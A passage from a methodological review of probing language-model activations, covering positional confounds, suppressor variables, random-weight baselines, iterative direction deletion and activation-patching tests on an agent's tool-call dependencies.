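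Harder problems produce longer chains, and their raw paths were less direct. After regressing directness on the logarithm of chain length, Gjølbye and colleagues found that harder problems tended to have more direct paths. An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose directness has a correlation of −0.3 with difficulty and −0.8 with log length, and difficulty has a correlation of 0.6 with log length. Regressing log length out of directness changes its correlation with difficulty to

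(−0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6) / √(1 − 0.8²) = +0.30

The size of the reversal varied between domains. For programming problems, the median corrected correlation was +0.41 for reasoning models and −0.04 for comparable models without reasoning training. For logic puzzles, both medians were positive (+0.26 and +0.24). For mathematics, they were +0.05 and −0.11. These correlations involve properties of paths, not probe scores, but a probe trained on vectors from chains of different lengths could have the same problem.

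### Requiring a margin over the best baseline

Subhnil and colleagues set a 0.05 margin in advance as a practical standard, not to remove a confound. A probe's AUROC must exceed that of the best baseline without activations by at least this much, and the interval for the difference must exclude zero.

Their probe for predicting whether an answer is correct failed to reach it. The study contains enough results to compare several methods on the same probe (differences calculated before rounding):

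| | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Text features alone | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Activations alone | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Baselined difference | +0.035 | +0.036 |
| Gain from adding the probe's score to the text features | +0.037 | +0.041 |
| Activations alone, after regressing five variables out of the scores | 0.729 | 0.722 |

The five variables are trace length, problem difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer is a number. The residualized AUROC of 0.73 is above the chance level of 0.5, so the probe's scores still predict correctness after a linear adjustment for these variables. Adding the scores to the text features raises their AUROC by only about 0.04. The two results are compatible because the second measures how much the scores improve a prediction that already uses the text. The controls also differ, since most of the eleven text features aren't among the five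 variables.

Of these figures, the gain from adding the score is the closest to a conditional contribution, and its intervals exclude zero at both sizes. So the activations add information about correctness, but less than the margin requires. With a baseline near 0.78, a gain of 0.05 would remove almost a quarter of the baseline's ranking errors.

The probe for locating the failing step did worse and did not beat the trace-length rule in any of its ten runs. On average, it came within two steps of the labelled step in 46.3% of the held-out traces, against 46.9% for the rule, a difference of −0.6 percentage points (interval −2.6 to +1.4). On a second set of labels, the probe scored below the rule in all five runs, with 42.9% against the rule's 44.6%.

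These comparisons are baselined differences, so they don't rule out that the activations add information beyond trace length. In each run, exactly one of the two methods found the failing step in 32% to 37% of the traces, and each succeeded alone about equally often. Always choosing the better prediction would raise the success rate to about 62% to 65%. Real predictors can't choose that well, and some of the disagreement is luck. But in the one training scheme where averaging five probes beat the rule, the margin was 2.6 points (interval 0.2 to 5.0). A more direct test would also give the probe the rule's prediction as an input.

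A third experiment used a classifier to separate problems that the model couldn't solve from problems where a recoverable attempt went wrong partway. The classifier used transcoder activations, a sparse re-encoding of each MLP's input. It beat the strongest baseline by 0.055 for the larger model and 0.049 for the smaller, so only the larger model's result met the margin. This difference between the models means little, because reordering the data's rows alone could move a baseline's AUROC by about 0.01.

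The ordinary activations from the same layers scored 0.646 and 0.580, below the best baselines at 0.666 and 0.618. The transcoder adds no Shannon information, but it may make the existing information easier for a linear classifier to use. Subhnil and colleagues didn't test whether a random encoding of the same size would do as well.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it estimates | Main weakness |
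|---|---|---|
| Conditional contribution | Improvement from adding activations to positional features | Depends on fitting both probes well; small in AUROC when the baseline is strong |
| Plain label permutation | Whether the probe can predict the labels at all | Position alone can produce a positive result |
| Origin control | Score on real labels minus score on random labels tied to position | The random labels may be much harder to predict from position than the real ones |
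| Within-position shuffling | Score on real labels minus what the probe achieves through position | Limited by how well the activations encode position |
| Stratified or covariate-adjusted AUROC | Ranking of examples at the same position | Few usable pairs; unstable when a position has few positives or negatives |
| Conflict cases | Whether scores follow the property or its rival when they disagree | Unrepresentative examples |
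| Residualized activations | What a probe can predict after removal of the fitted effect of position | Can leave curved effects behind, or remove the property along with the confound |
| Residualized scores or partial correlation | Association that remains after adjusting for the controls | Depends on the controls and the form of the regression; not a gain in prediction |
| Margin over the best baseline | Whether activations alone are better by a useful amount | Can miss information that only helps in combination with the baseline |

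## Does a positive contribution mean the activations hold non-positional information?

A positive conditional contribution supports a claim about how two probes compare on one kind of data. For direct dependencies in the retail runs, Sun and Kazakov showed that a logistic regression probe given the activations and five positional numbers ranks pairs in held-out runs better than a probe given the five numbers alone. The two probes' AUROCs don't establish the stronger claim that the activations contain non-positional information about dependencies.

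Let P be a complete record of position: every index, token offset and length. The baseline B contains a few quantities computed from P, and a probe in V can combine them only in certain ways. A conditional contribution measures what the activations add when a probe in V already has B. The stronger claim, that the activations hold non-positional information, is about what they would add to all of P with no limit on how P is used.

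The contribution can be positive even if the activations hold only positional information. If they do hold other information, it may be uninteresting, such as the name of a tool that anyone could read in the log.

### When the activations encode position in a better form

Suppose every run has three steps, and the label is positive only at step 2. The baseline is a logistic regression on the raw step number. Its score can only rise or fall steadily with that number, so it ranks a positive at step 2 above the negatives at one end and below those at the other, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose one entry of the activation vector is 1 at step 2 and 0 elsewhere. The joint probe's AUROC is 1.0, so the conditional contribution is +0.5, the largest possible gain over a baseline at chance.

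But the step number determines everything in the activations. The best linear probe on the step number gives every example a probability of 1/3 and has a log loss of 0.92 bits, while the joint probe's log loss approaches 0. The conditional V-information is therefore 0.92 bits, although Shannon's conditional mutual information is zero. The two measures differ because a linear probe can't get the label from the raw step number, and the activations supply that number in a form the probe can use.

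Adding the square of the step number to the baseline removes the gain, because

−(step − 2)² = −step² + 4 × step − 4

is a weighted sum of the step number and its square. It equals 0 at step 2 and −1 at the other two steps, so the baseline also scores 1.0. The general remedy is a more flexible baseline, with the bins, splines and interactions described earlier.

In the retail runs, Sun and Kazakov's small neural network on the five positional numbers did no better than the linear baseline. If position explained the whole contribution, some function of those five numbers would score about 0.869, and the network's score was not close to that. The random-weights model is weaker evidence that the activations hold non-positional information. Its activations also carry position and added nothing to the baseline, but they may encode position less conveniently than a trained model's activations do.

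Another check compares examples from similar positions. Jeong and colleagues divided reasoning traces into fifths and scored their probes for Qwen3-8B within each fifth. The average AUROC stayed between 0.916 and 0.973, so the difference between early and late text can't explain most of the probes' success. A fifth of a long trace still covers many positions, so the shuffled-label controls that Mehrafarin and Konstas ran at each token position are stricter.

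A more flexible baseline doesn't help if it lacks the positional quantity that matters, such as the token offset when the label depends on the amount of text.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Hot weather raises both, and their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a noisy measure of temperature, reduced it only to 0.33, which was still statistically significant. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, 92% produced a false finding of this kind.

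More data makes this error more likely, because the imperfect control leaves behind a small real association that a test can detect in a large sample. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 30,000 observations, correlations of 0.2 and fairly unreliable measures, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 76%. A narrow bootstrap interval around a conditional contribution therefore does not show whether the baseline measured position well.

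The distance to the end of the text is easy to leave out of a baseline, and a baseline made up of the step index and the token offset doesn't include it. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens of an answer remained. With Qwen3-4B on grade-school mathematics problems, the average error was high in the early layers and levelled off at around 80 tokens in the upper third of the model. If the label depends on the distance to the end, the activations can make a positive contribution by predicting where the text will end. Describing that prediction as non-positional information would be misleading.

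### When the activations correct the baseline

Activations can also improve a prediction without containing any information about the label by themselves. Suppose half of an agent's runs open with a preamble of 100 tokens. Independently of this, half of the examples come from after the agent has written a 100-token plan, and these are the positives. The baseline B is the token offset, in units of 100 tokens. The activations R record only whether the run had a preamble. The four combinations are equally common:

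| Preamble (N) | Plan written (Y) | Offset (B = Y + N) | Activations (R = N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Positives have an offset of 1 or 2, and negatives have 0 or 1. The positive scores higher in three of the four pairings and ties in the other, so the baseline's AUROC is 3.5/4 = 0.875. The activations alone score 0.5 because a preamble is equally common among positives and negatives. But B − R = Y, so the joint probe scores 1.0. The conditional contribution is +0.125 AUROC, or 0.5 bits, and the baselined difference is −0.375 AUROC.

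The activations help because an offset of 1 can mean either a preamble and no plan or a plan and no preamble. Knowing whether there was a preamble distinguishes the two cases, even though the preamble and the label are unrelated across the dataset.

Statisticians call a variable like R a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A model that predicts the disease from blood pressure can then improve by adjusting for age. The preamble case has the same structure as the paper's simplest mathematical example, in which one feature equals the label minus an independent nuisance variable and the other equals that nuisance variable.

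Haufe and colleagues mainly address methods that rank a model's inputs by importance, many of which rank suppressors highly. Treating a joint probe's weights as a measure of importance would be the same mistake. In the preamble example, the weight on R is as large as the weight on B, with the opposite sign. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) works through a similar two-feature case, in which one feature alone predicts the label no better than chance, but weights of 1 and −1 on the two features recover it perfectly.

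Suppression is usually partial. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, one feature is the label, coded as ±1, plus noise, and the other is pure noise correlated with the first feature's noise. If the first feature's noise has a variance of 0.8 and the correlation is 0.8, the first feature alone has an AUROC of 0.943 and the two together have an AUROC of 0.996.

Something similar could happen in the retail runs. A customer who gives the wrong postcode may cause a failed lookup, which adds one to the number of every later call. If the activations record the failed lookup, a joint probe can correct the call numbers for it without any other information about which calls depend on which.

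Scoring the activations alone gives a partial check. If that score is at chance and the joint probe still beats the baseline, the activations help only in combination with the baseline. A score above chance doesn't rule out suppression, because the activations may contain both the offset and the preamble. Comparing examples at the same offset doesn't rule it out either, because at an offset of 1 the presence of a preamble perfectly separates positives from negatives. The direct remedy is to add the suspected nuisance variable to the baseline, in this case by also measuring the offset from the end of the preamble.

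A suppressor can be positional or non-positional, depending on what it records. The length of a preamble is positional information, for example. The language of a conversation is non-positional, but it changes how many tokens the same sentence takes, so a probe could use it to correct an offset just as it could use preamble length.

### Unique information and synergy

Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, describe a way to separate these possibilities. They divide the information that two inputs carry about a label into a shared part that either input provides, a unique part for each input, and synergy, which is available only from the two together. Written for B and R, the parts must satisfy

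I(Y; B) = shared + unique to B

I(Y; R) = shared + unique to R

I(Y; B, R) = shared + unique to B + unique to R + synergy

Subtracting the first line from the third gives

I(Y; R | B) = unique to R + synergy

The conditional information is the sum of the information unique to R and the synergy, so its size doesn't reveal how much of it is synergy. In the preamble example, I(Y; R) is zero. Since none of the parts can be negative, the shared information and the information unique to R must both be zero, and all 0.5 bits are synergy. In the three-step example, the conditional information is zero because the step number determines the label. All the information the activations hold about the label is shared with the step number, and the positive contribution comes only from the linear probe's limits.

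It is harder to separate unique information from synergy when both may be present. *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) notes that researchers don't agree on how to define the parts. In the earlier coin example, B revealed 90% of the flips and R revealed the other 10%. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure counts R's 0.1 bits beyond B as synergy and assigns R no unique information, even though those bits seem unique. Under their definition, R has unique information only if someone with R alone could make some decision better than someone with B alone. No such decision exists, because B reveals far more flips than R does. "Information beyond the baseline" is therefore a better name for a conditional contribution than "unique information", because it is accurate under any of the definitions.

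### When the baseline omits a surface feature

A positional baseline leaves out everything else visible in the text. The activation vector at the end of a tool call probably encodes which tool the agent called, because the name appears in the call. In the retail tasks, some tools are much more likely than others to return a value that a later call needs. A probe that reads tool names would therefore make a positive contribution. The information would be non-positional, but a short program could extract it from the log without the activations.

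Sun and Kazakov tested this with stronger baselines for direct dependencies:

| Baseline | AUROC of the baseline | Reported gain from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Five positional numbers, linear probe | 0.792 | +0.0775 |
| Five positional numbers, small neural network | 0.781 | Not reported |
| Position and tool names | 0.823 | +0.0413 |
| Position, tool names and text overlap | 0.830 | +0.039 |

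The tool-name baseline includes the name of each call's tool and a feature for each combination of the two. The gain over this baseline is +0.0413, with an interval from +0.019 to +0.062. Sun and Kazakov don't give the joint probe's score, but adding the gain to the baseline's 0.823 gives 0.864, slightly below the 0.869 for activations alone. The gain therefore probably comes from a real joint probe, which did slightly worse with the extra inputs than without them.

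Another comparison included only pairs that used the same two tools. Across 23 such groups, the activations had an AUROC of 0.774, so they distinguish dependent from independent pairs even when the tool names are identical. But position still varies within these groups. For example, two order lookups may be next to each other in one run and six calls apart in another.

The overlap baseline has 36 features, including how much of the earlier call's output reappears in the later call's arguments. Its baselined difference is +0.039. The conditional contribution is almost the same, about +0.040, because the 36 features added little to the activations.

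This baseline, which Sun and Kazakov call a "surface-form ceiling", scores well below what is possible from the text alone. The labels come from a rule about repeated characters, so a program that applied the rule to the text would score 1.0 and leave nothing for the activations to add. The result shows that the activations improve on these 36 features. No probing result could show that the activations contain something absent from the text, because the model computes them from the text.

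The probe's linear form is another reason for caution. A linear probe on two joined vectors scores each call separately and adds the two scores. The five positional features don't change this, because none of them multiplies i by j. If the joint probe ranks call 1 above call 3 as the source for call 4, it must do the same for call 5, whatever values the calls passed on. Its gain can come from recognizing calls whose output tends to be reused and calls that tend to reuse something, but not from matching a particular source to the call that reuses its output.

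Single calls carry a lot of this information. A probe applied to one call at a time predicted whether a later call would refer to it, with an AUROC of 0.884 on 481 calls. A neural network given both activation vectors could have matched sources to users, but it scored 0.866, no better than the linear probe. So the positive contribution is evidence that the activations describe each call's role better than the call's number does, and weaker evidence that they represent the individual links between calls.

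Jeong and colleagues compared probes on activations with classifiers trained on the words in each piece of reasoning. The probes did better overall in all three models, but the text classifier was slightly better at detecting when a model was breaking a problem into parts. Models tend to use stock phrases for this step.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) made the surface cues misleading instead of adding them to a baseline. It probes for the capabilities a request requires, such as whether fulfilling it would change something in the world, and includes 220 requests with deceptive wording. On these, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right about 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for two strong text classifiers, one of them built on sentence embeddings. The paper claims only that the probes capture information beyond the cues used by "the tested baselines", and any claim about a conditional contribution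 should be limited in the same way.

Controlling for one surface feature may leave others that are just as informative. When Sahoo and colleagues restricted their data to questions with four options, their probe still separated the two remaining kinds of reasoning almost perfectly. But each kind came from a different benchmark, with its own vocabulary and subject matter. With only position and the number of options in the baseline, the activations would have made a large contribution that a researcher could easily have mistaken for evidence of separate ways of reasoning.

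### How the baseline changes the size of the gain

How much the same activations contribute depends on what is already in the baseline. In the retail runs, adding tool names raised the baseline by 0.031 but didn't raise the joint score, so the activations' contribution fell from +0.0775 to +0.0413. Nearly half of the original gain overlaps with information that tool names can supply.

*Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2012) studied this dependence in medical prediction by simulating thousands of scenarios in which a new risk factor joined an existing model. The gain in AUROC was smaller when the existing model was more accurate, and smaller still when the new factor correlated with the old predictor. The paper also used data on 8,635 patients with heart failure to predict death within 30 days. Adding whether the medical record described the patient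 as frail raised the AUROC from 0.636 to 0.641 in a model that contained only age, and from 0.753 to 0.754 in a model that contained a score based on ten patient characteristics.

*Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* points out that a new predictor can be statistically significant and still barely raise an AUROC that is already high.

The choice of label also matters. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with text classifiers on several labels. In predicting whether the model would answer correctly, the probe scored 2.4 percentage points higher than the strongest baseline, within the variation between folds. In predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up, it scored 7.4 points higher than a classifier based on word frequencies, about four times the variation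 between folds. Both figures are baselined differences, so joint probes might have shown larger gains.

Sun and Kazakov accept that the size of their result depends on the baseline, and they do not treat the figure from any one benchmark as definitive. Results from different studies can be compared only if the studies use at least the same baseline features and similar labels. Within a study, it helps to report the gain over a series of baselines, starting with position, then adding tool names and then text features, to show which additions reduce the gain.

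### What a zero or negative result leaves open

Hewitt and colleagues proved that the population value can't be below zero when the score is log loss, so a negative estimate under that score is due to the fitting or the sample.

A true value of zero means that, for this probe family, the activations add nothing to the baseline. They may still encode the property very well, as in the earlier example where every run opened the file at step 6. The same problem arises with labels that follow from how the researcher built the dataset. One label in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* is whether a question concerns events after the model's training data ends. The question's category completely determines this label, so no probe could make a positive contribution over a baseline that included category, and the study leaves category out of the comparison.

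The information may also be present in a form that the probe can't read, as it was for black and white squares in the Othello experiment. Or the researcher may have taken the activations from the wrong place. Versions of the retail probe that used less input, such as the vector from only one of the two calls, scored 0.03 to 0.08 lower than the full version. A loss of that size could have hidden most or all of the +0.0775.

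Many null results are imprecise. Sun and Kazakov also tried to predict early in a run whether it would fail. At a horizon of two calls, their dependency probe's features scored 0.616 and the best positional baseline scored 0.653. The difference was −0.037, with an interval from −0.11 to +0.04, and only 13 of the 105 runs succeeded. As on TaskBench, this is only a baselined difference.

To test whether an experiment could detect an effect, a researcher can add a weak artificial signal to the activations and repeat the whole procedure. The signal should be unrelated to position and have a known relationship to the label. If the joint probe fails to detect an added signal that should raise the AUROC by 0.05, a contribution near zero in the real data is no evidence against a real signal of that size.

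## Does a positive contribution mean the model computed or uses the information?

A positive conditional contribution shows that the activations help a probe. It doesn't show that training produced the information or that the model uses it. Researchers run the same test on a model with random weights to check for an effect of training, and they change the activations to check whether the model uses the information.

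### What a model with random weights passes on

Probes can do well on models that have learned nothing. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, note that earlier studies had found surprisingly strong results on randomly initialized models, for single words and for whole sentences. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example, in which a simple probe on a randomly initialized BERT predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews better than chance. (The salmon appeared in a 2009 brain-imaging study. Standard analyses of its scans found responses to photographs of people, although it was dead.)

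Random weights scramble the text without destroying it. Let x be a token's embedding and M a square matrix of random numbers. Such a matrix almost always has an inverse, so for any probe weights v on x there are weights on Mx that give the same output:

(M⁻ᵀv)·(Mx) = v·x

Here M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M's transpose. A linear probe without a penalty can therefore make the same predictions after a random layer multiplies its input by M. Attention with random weights also adds information about earlier tokens. If the attention scores are all about equal, the token at index i receives M times the average embedding of the first i + 1 tokens. A token that has occurred c times makes up c/(i + 1) of that average, so a probe can estimate which tool names have come up and how often. It can also infer the position from the opening token's share, as in the earlier causal-mask example.

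Sun and Kazakov attribute the signal in their random-weights model to RoPE spreading through the layers, because a probe on its layer 0 was close to chance. But the causal mask also supplies position, and attention supplies the words of earlier calls, so the layer 0 result isn't evidence for RoPE in particular.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-encode activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers scored each feature by having one language model describe what activates it, then testing how well a language model could use that description to judge which tokens activate the feature. In Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the features of randomized models often scored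 about as well as those of trained models, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance, so high scores depend on tokens having consistent vectors.

In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the randomized models they stayed tied to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues claim that the usual scores fail to show anything extra that sparse autoencoders learn from trained models, not that they learn nothing extra. Their experiment doesn't test probes, but it shows why a score should be compared with the score from a random model as well as with chance.

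Trained models usually beat untrained ones when the measure is suitable. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for small groups of activation entries that pick out related words. The scores were 0.60 to 0.68 in untrained versions of three recent models and 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained versions. The paper attributes the untrained models' scores above 0.5 to similarities between input embeddings that persist through the random layers.

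### Which random model to compare with

For conditional probing, the natural comparison is between the trained model's contribution and the random model's, with the same positional baseline. Sun and Kazakov's random model contributed −0.053, partly because of how they fitted the probe. If the trained model contributes clearly more than the random one, that is evidence that training made the information easier to read, but it doesn't show which part of training was responsible.

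The choice of random model can change the size of the gap between it and the trained model. If a researcher randomizes every weight, including the embeddings, the trained model may outperform the random one only because its embeddings place similar words close together. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings and used random matrices above them, which isolates the contribution of the later layers. Heap and colleagues randomized Pythia's weights, including the embeddings in one version and keeping them trained in another, and also tested its original weights from before training. The randomized weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and they gave results closer to the trained model's than the original weights did.

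*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends several other comparisons, including randomizing only one block of layers and using partly trained checkpoints. It also suggests randomly rotating the activations. This rotation is useful for testing claims about individual activation entries but not for testing a linear probe, which can rotate its weights to match.

A random model is also one draw from many possible ones. With 20 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Sun and Kazakov report one random-weights model, so the variation between draws is unknown. More draws would require running the same text through newly randomized models, with no training.

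### What a layer-by-layer profile can show

A profile gives the probe's score at each layer. If the score rises between two layers, the property has become easier to read at that token. Mechanistic Validity's *E02 — Linear Probe*, a guide to interpretability methods, takes a sudden rise at a layer to mean that the layer "computes or consolidates the variable".

The contribution can be positive even if no layer has computed which calls depend on each other. At layer 0, the vector at the end of a tool call represents only a formatting token. Once attention copies some of the call's text to that token, the probe has more information to predict from. Probe results also improved after layer 0 in Sun and Kazakov's random model, which had learned nothing.

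Their profile also covers only seven layers: 0, 14, 28, 41, 50, 57 and 64. The published scores therefore show only that the main rise happens somewhere between layers 0 and 14. Probing every layer would help, as would conditioning each layer on the previous one, as Kunz and Kuhlmann did. Running the same profile on a random model would show how much of the rise comes from attention moving text around. None of this would show that later layers use the information.

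### Why readable information can be idle

Later layers may not use a direction that a probe can read, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out. The probe may also rely on something correlated with the property. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements into features from a sparse autoencoder. They found that the features most closely aligned with the probe weren't necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour.

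Sometimes the architecture limits how the model can use the information a probe finds. After the last layer, the model uses a token's vector only to calculate probabilities for the next token, and later tokens can't attend to it. Sun and Kazakov's probe on layer 64 scored 0.867 for direct dependencies, but the information in that layer's vector at the end of call 1 can affect call 4 only through the choice of the next token.

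*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that probe accuracy and causal effect can differ in an image model that counts objects. In the last layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from activations at the parts of the image that contained objects, but replacing those activations didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, yet replacing the activations there could change the answer from 1 to 2. A low probe score therefore doesn't show that a vector is unimportant.

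### Removing the information

One way to test whether a model uses a property is to remove it from the model's representation and measure how the predictions change. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach. In one experiment, the researchers removed part-of-speech information before the layer that predicts words. Overall, they found that a high probe score didn't mean the model used the property for its main task.

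A common shortcut is to delete only the probe's own direction. If ŵ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new vector is

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that the size of the accuracy loss doesn't show whether the model needed the property, because the property is usually still there. Researchers often treat a large loss as evidence that the model needed it, and no loss as evidence that it didn't.

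Suppose a label y is stored twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first entry. Deleting the probe's direction gives (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second entry. If the model relies on the first entry, its accuracy collapses even though y is still available. If it relies on the second, its accuracy doesn't change, although the model still needs y.

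Jiang trained five kinds of small four-layer models: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which carries a running state instead of using attention), and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Each kind was trained on three tasks, which were tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, combining permutations of three objects, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. Using four random seeds for each model and task gave 60 cases. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of them.

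The proposed remedy is to repeat the deletion. The researcher fits a probe, deletes its direction, fits another to what remains, and continues until no linear probe beats chance. The researcher then removes the subspace spanned by all the deleted directions while the model runs and, as a control, does the same with an equal number of random directions. The table gives some of the results, showing the drop in accuracy as a share of the model's accuracy above chance.

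| Task and model | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy afterwards | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 (chance 0.5) | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 (chance 0.167) | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Odd or even, Mamba | 72 | 0.512 (chance 0.5) | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Odd or even, transformer | 96 | 0.656 (chance 0.5) | 0.945 | 0.001 |
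| Odd or even, LSTM | 100 | 0.859 (chance 0.5) | 0.965 | 0.000 |

On the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, the loss was at least 0.78 in nine of ten combinations of task and model. According to the main text, deleting a single direction had caused a loss of at most 4.9%, so Jiang concludes that representations that had seemed unused account for most of the models' performance on the task. This contrast is less certain than the subspace results, because an appendix lists single-direction losses on the odd-or-even task of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer.

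The two Mamba-2 rows are the strongest evidence, since the new probes were close to chance and the models lost nearly all their accuracy. The LSTM row is much weaker because a new probe was still right 86% of the time after 100 deletions. Jiang's objection applies there, since the model lost its accuracy while the information remained readable. Only three of the fifteen combinations reached chance with every seed before the limit of 100 directions. In fine-tuned models with 130 and 160 million parameters, only 4 of 16 cases reached chance, even with a limit of 256. For bracket counting, the full deletion removed so much of the layer that random deletions also did serious damage.

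One of the four Mamba seeds on the odd-or-even task gave the opposite result. Deleting 23 directions brought a new probe down to 0.514, but the model's accuracy didn't change. The model may still have encoded the answer nonlinearly, but it is hard to see how it could have used that encoding, because normally only a normalization step and an output layer follow the last Mamba layer.

Jiang also found that in a fine-tuned 160-million-parameter Pythia model counting brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 11 (98.8%), but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7.

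If a label depends on position, deleting the directions that predict the label will also delete some positional information, so a drop in accuracy may show only that the model uses position. One possible control is to shuffle the labels within each position, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did, then find the directions that predict the shuffled labels and delete those instead. If accuracy drops by the same amount, the experiment hasn't shown that the model uses anything beyond position. If deleting the directions for the real labels doesn't lower accuracy, the result is also inconclusive, because another part of the model may hold the same information and compensate.

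### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching replaces an activation instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the model on a donor input and a target input, copies a vector from the donor run into the target run, and lets the target run continue. If the target run's output moves towards the donor's, the copied vector affects the output. In Jiang's fine-tuned Mamba model, copying one token's vector at layer 22 recovered 97.5% of the difference between the two runs' outputs on the odd-or-even task. The vector was almost sufficient to determine the answer, but this result doesn't show which part of the vector mattered.

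Sun and Kazakov used patching to test whether the information in their agent's activations has any effect. They found 80 pairs of retail runs that begin with the same sequence of tools but differ in one dependency within that sequence. The call numbers are the same in both runs of a pair, so they can't explain the difference in the label. Sun and Kazakov then copied the vector at the end of the earlier call from one run to the other.

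They first did this without running the model again, by replacing one layer's stored vector, recalculating the seven-layer average and checking whether the probe's output moved towards the donor's label. The largest average shift was +0.016, at layer 57, where 97.5% of pairs moved in the expected direction. But the patched vector is part of the probe's input, so the output was bound to change, and Sun and Kazakov accept that the method partly guarantees the result. The calculation shows that the probe can tell the two runs apart, but not that the change spreads through the model.

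In the next experiment, the researchers let the patch affect all later tokens and read the probe at the end of the later call, which they hadn't patched.

| Patched layer | Shift from stored vectors | Shift at the later call (95% interval) | Pairs that moved towards the donor at the later call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.0038 (−0.0133 to +0.0223) | 50% |
| 14 | +0.00005 | −0.0033 (−0.0100 to +0.0030) | 46.2% |
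| 41 | +0.0002 | −0.0113 (−0.0220 to −0.0009) | 55% |
| 57 | +0.0161 | +0.0082 (+0.0055 to +0.0113) | 87.5% |

Sun and Kazakov conclude from the result at layer 57 that dependency information propagates through the residual stream. Their criterion, set in advance, required a positive interval in at least one middle or late layer. They describe the negative shift at layer 41 as an artefact of that layer. But a vector patched at layer 41 later passes through layer 57, so if it carried the donor's dependency forward, patching at layer 41 should also have moved the probe's reading towards the donor.

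The layer-0 control is also puzzling. With stored vectors, the shift was exactly zero, probably because both runs had the same token at that point. Copying an identical vector should change nothing in the second experiment either, yet the readings varied widely. Either "layer 0" refers to different places in the two experiments, or running the model again adds variation. The shift at layer 57 is within the control's interval, so we need the paired difference between the two layers to compare them, and the paper doesn't give it.

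The same problem is worse for Llama-3.3-70B. Patching at layers 60 and 78 produced shifts of +0.084 and +0.069, with intervals that exclude zero. But the layer-0 control averaged +0.080, with an interval from −0.011 to +0.176, and layer 20 gave a significant negative shift. These results are little evidence of propagation, because whatever moved the control could also have caused the shifts at layers 60 and 78.

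### What propagation without a change in behaviour supports

When Sun and Kazakov tested patches for an effect on behaviour, none moved the agent's next tool call towards the donor's, and the probability the model gave the donor's call barely changed. They claim only that the information propagates, not that it controls behaviour.

Even the claim about propagation needs care. Changing an earlier vector will usually change later vectors somehow, because later tokens attend to earlier ones. At layer 57, the change was in a direction the probe associates with the donor's label. But the researchers copied the whole vector, which also reflects the customer, the products and the tool's output, and any of these could have changed the probe's prediction. Copying vectors between runs that differ in content but have the same dependencies would show how much these other differences affect the prediction.

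The unchanged tool calls don't show that the agent ignores dependencies. The patch at layer 57 changed one token near the top of a 64-layer model, and the agent could still read the earlier tool's output in the text. Sun and Kazakov give no behavioural results for patches at layers 14 or 41, which would have had more layers left to take effect. Even if the 80 pairs were independent, zero changes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. They aren't independent, because there were only 120 runs, so some runs must appear in more than one pair.

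Experiments on speech models show that information can affect a model's output without determining its answer. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) patched a middle layer of a model that identifies emotions. Compared with a random control, the patch raised the scores for the donor's emotion by 0.190, but it rarely changed the answer. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studied information about tone of voice that models only partly expressed in their answers. Pushing the activations towards one category made the matching answer more likely, so the information did have an effect, but it was too weak in normal use. By contrast, Sun and Kazakov's patch had no measurable effect even on the output probabilities.

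A stronger test of use would intervene at the earlier call across many layers and check whether the agent still passes the right value to the later one. It would also need random deletions of the same size for comparison, and new probes fitted after the intervention to confirm that the dependency is gone.

### When causal use doesn't matter

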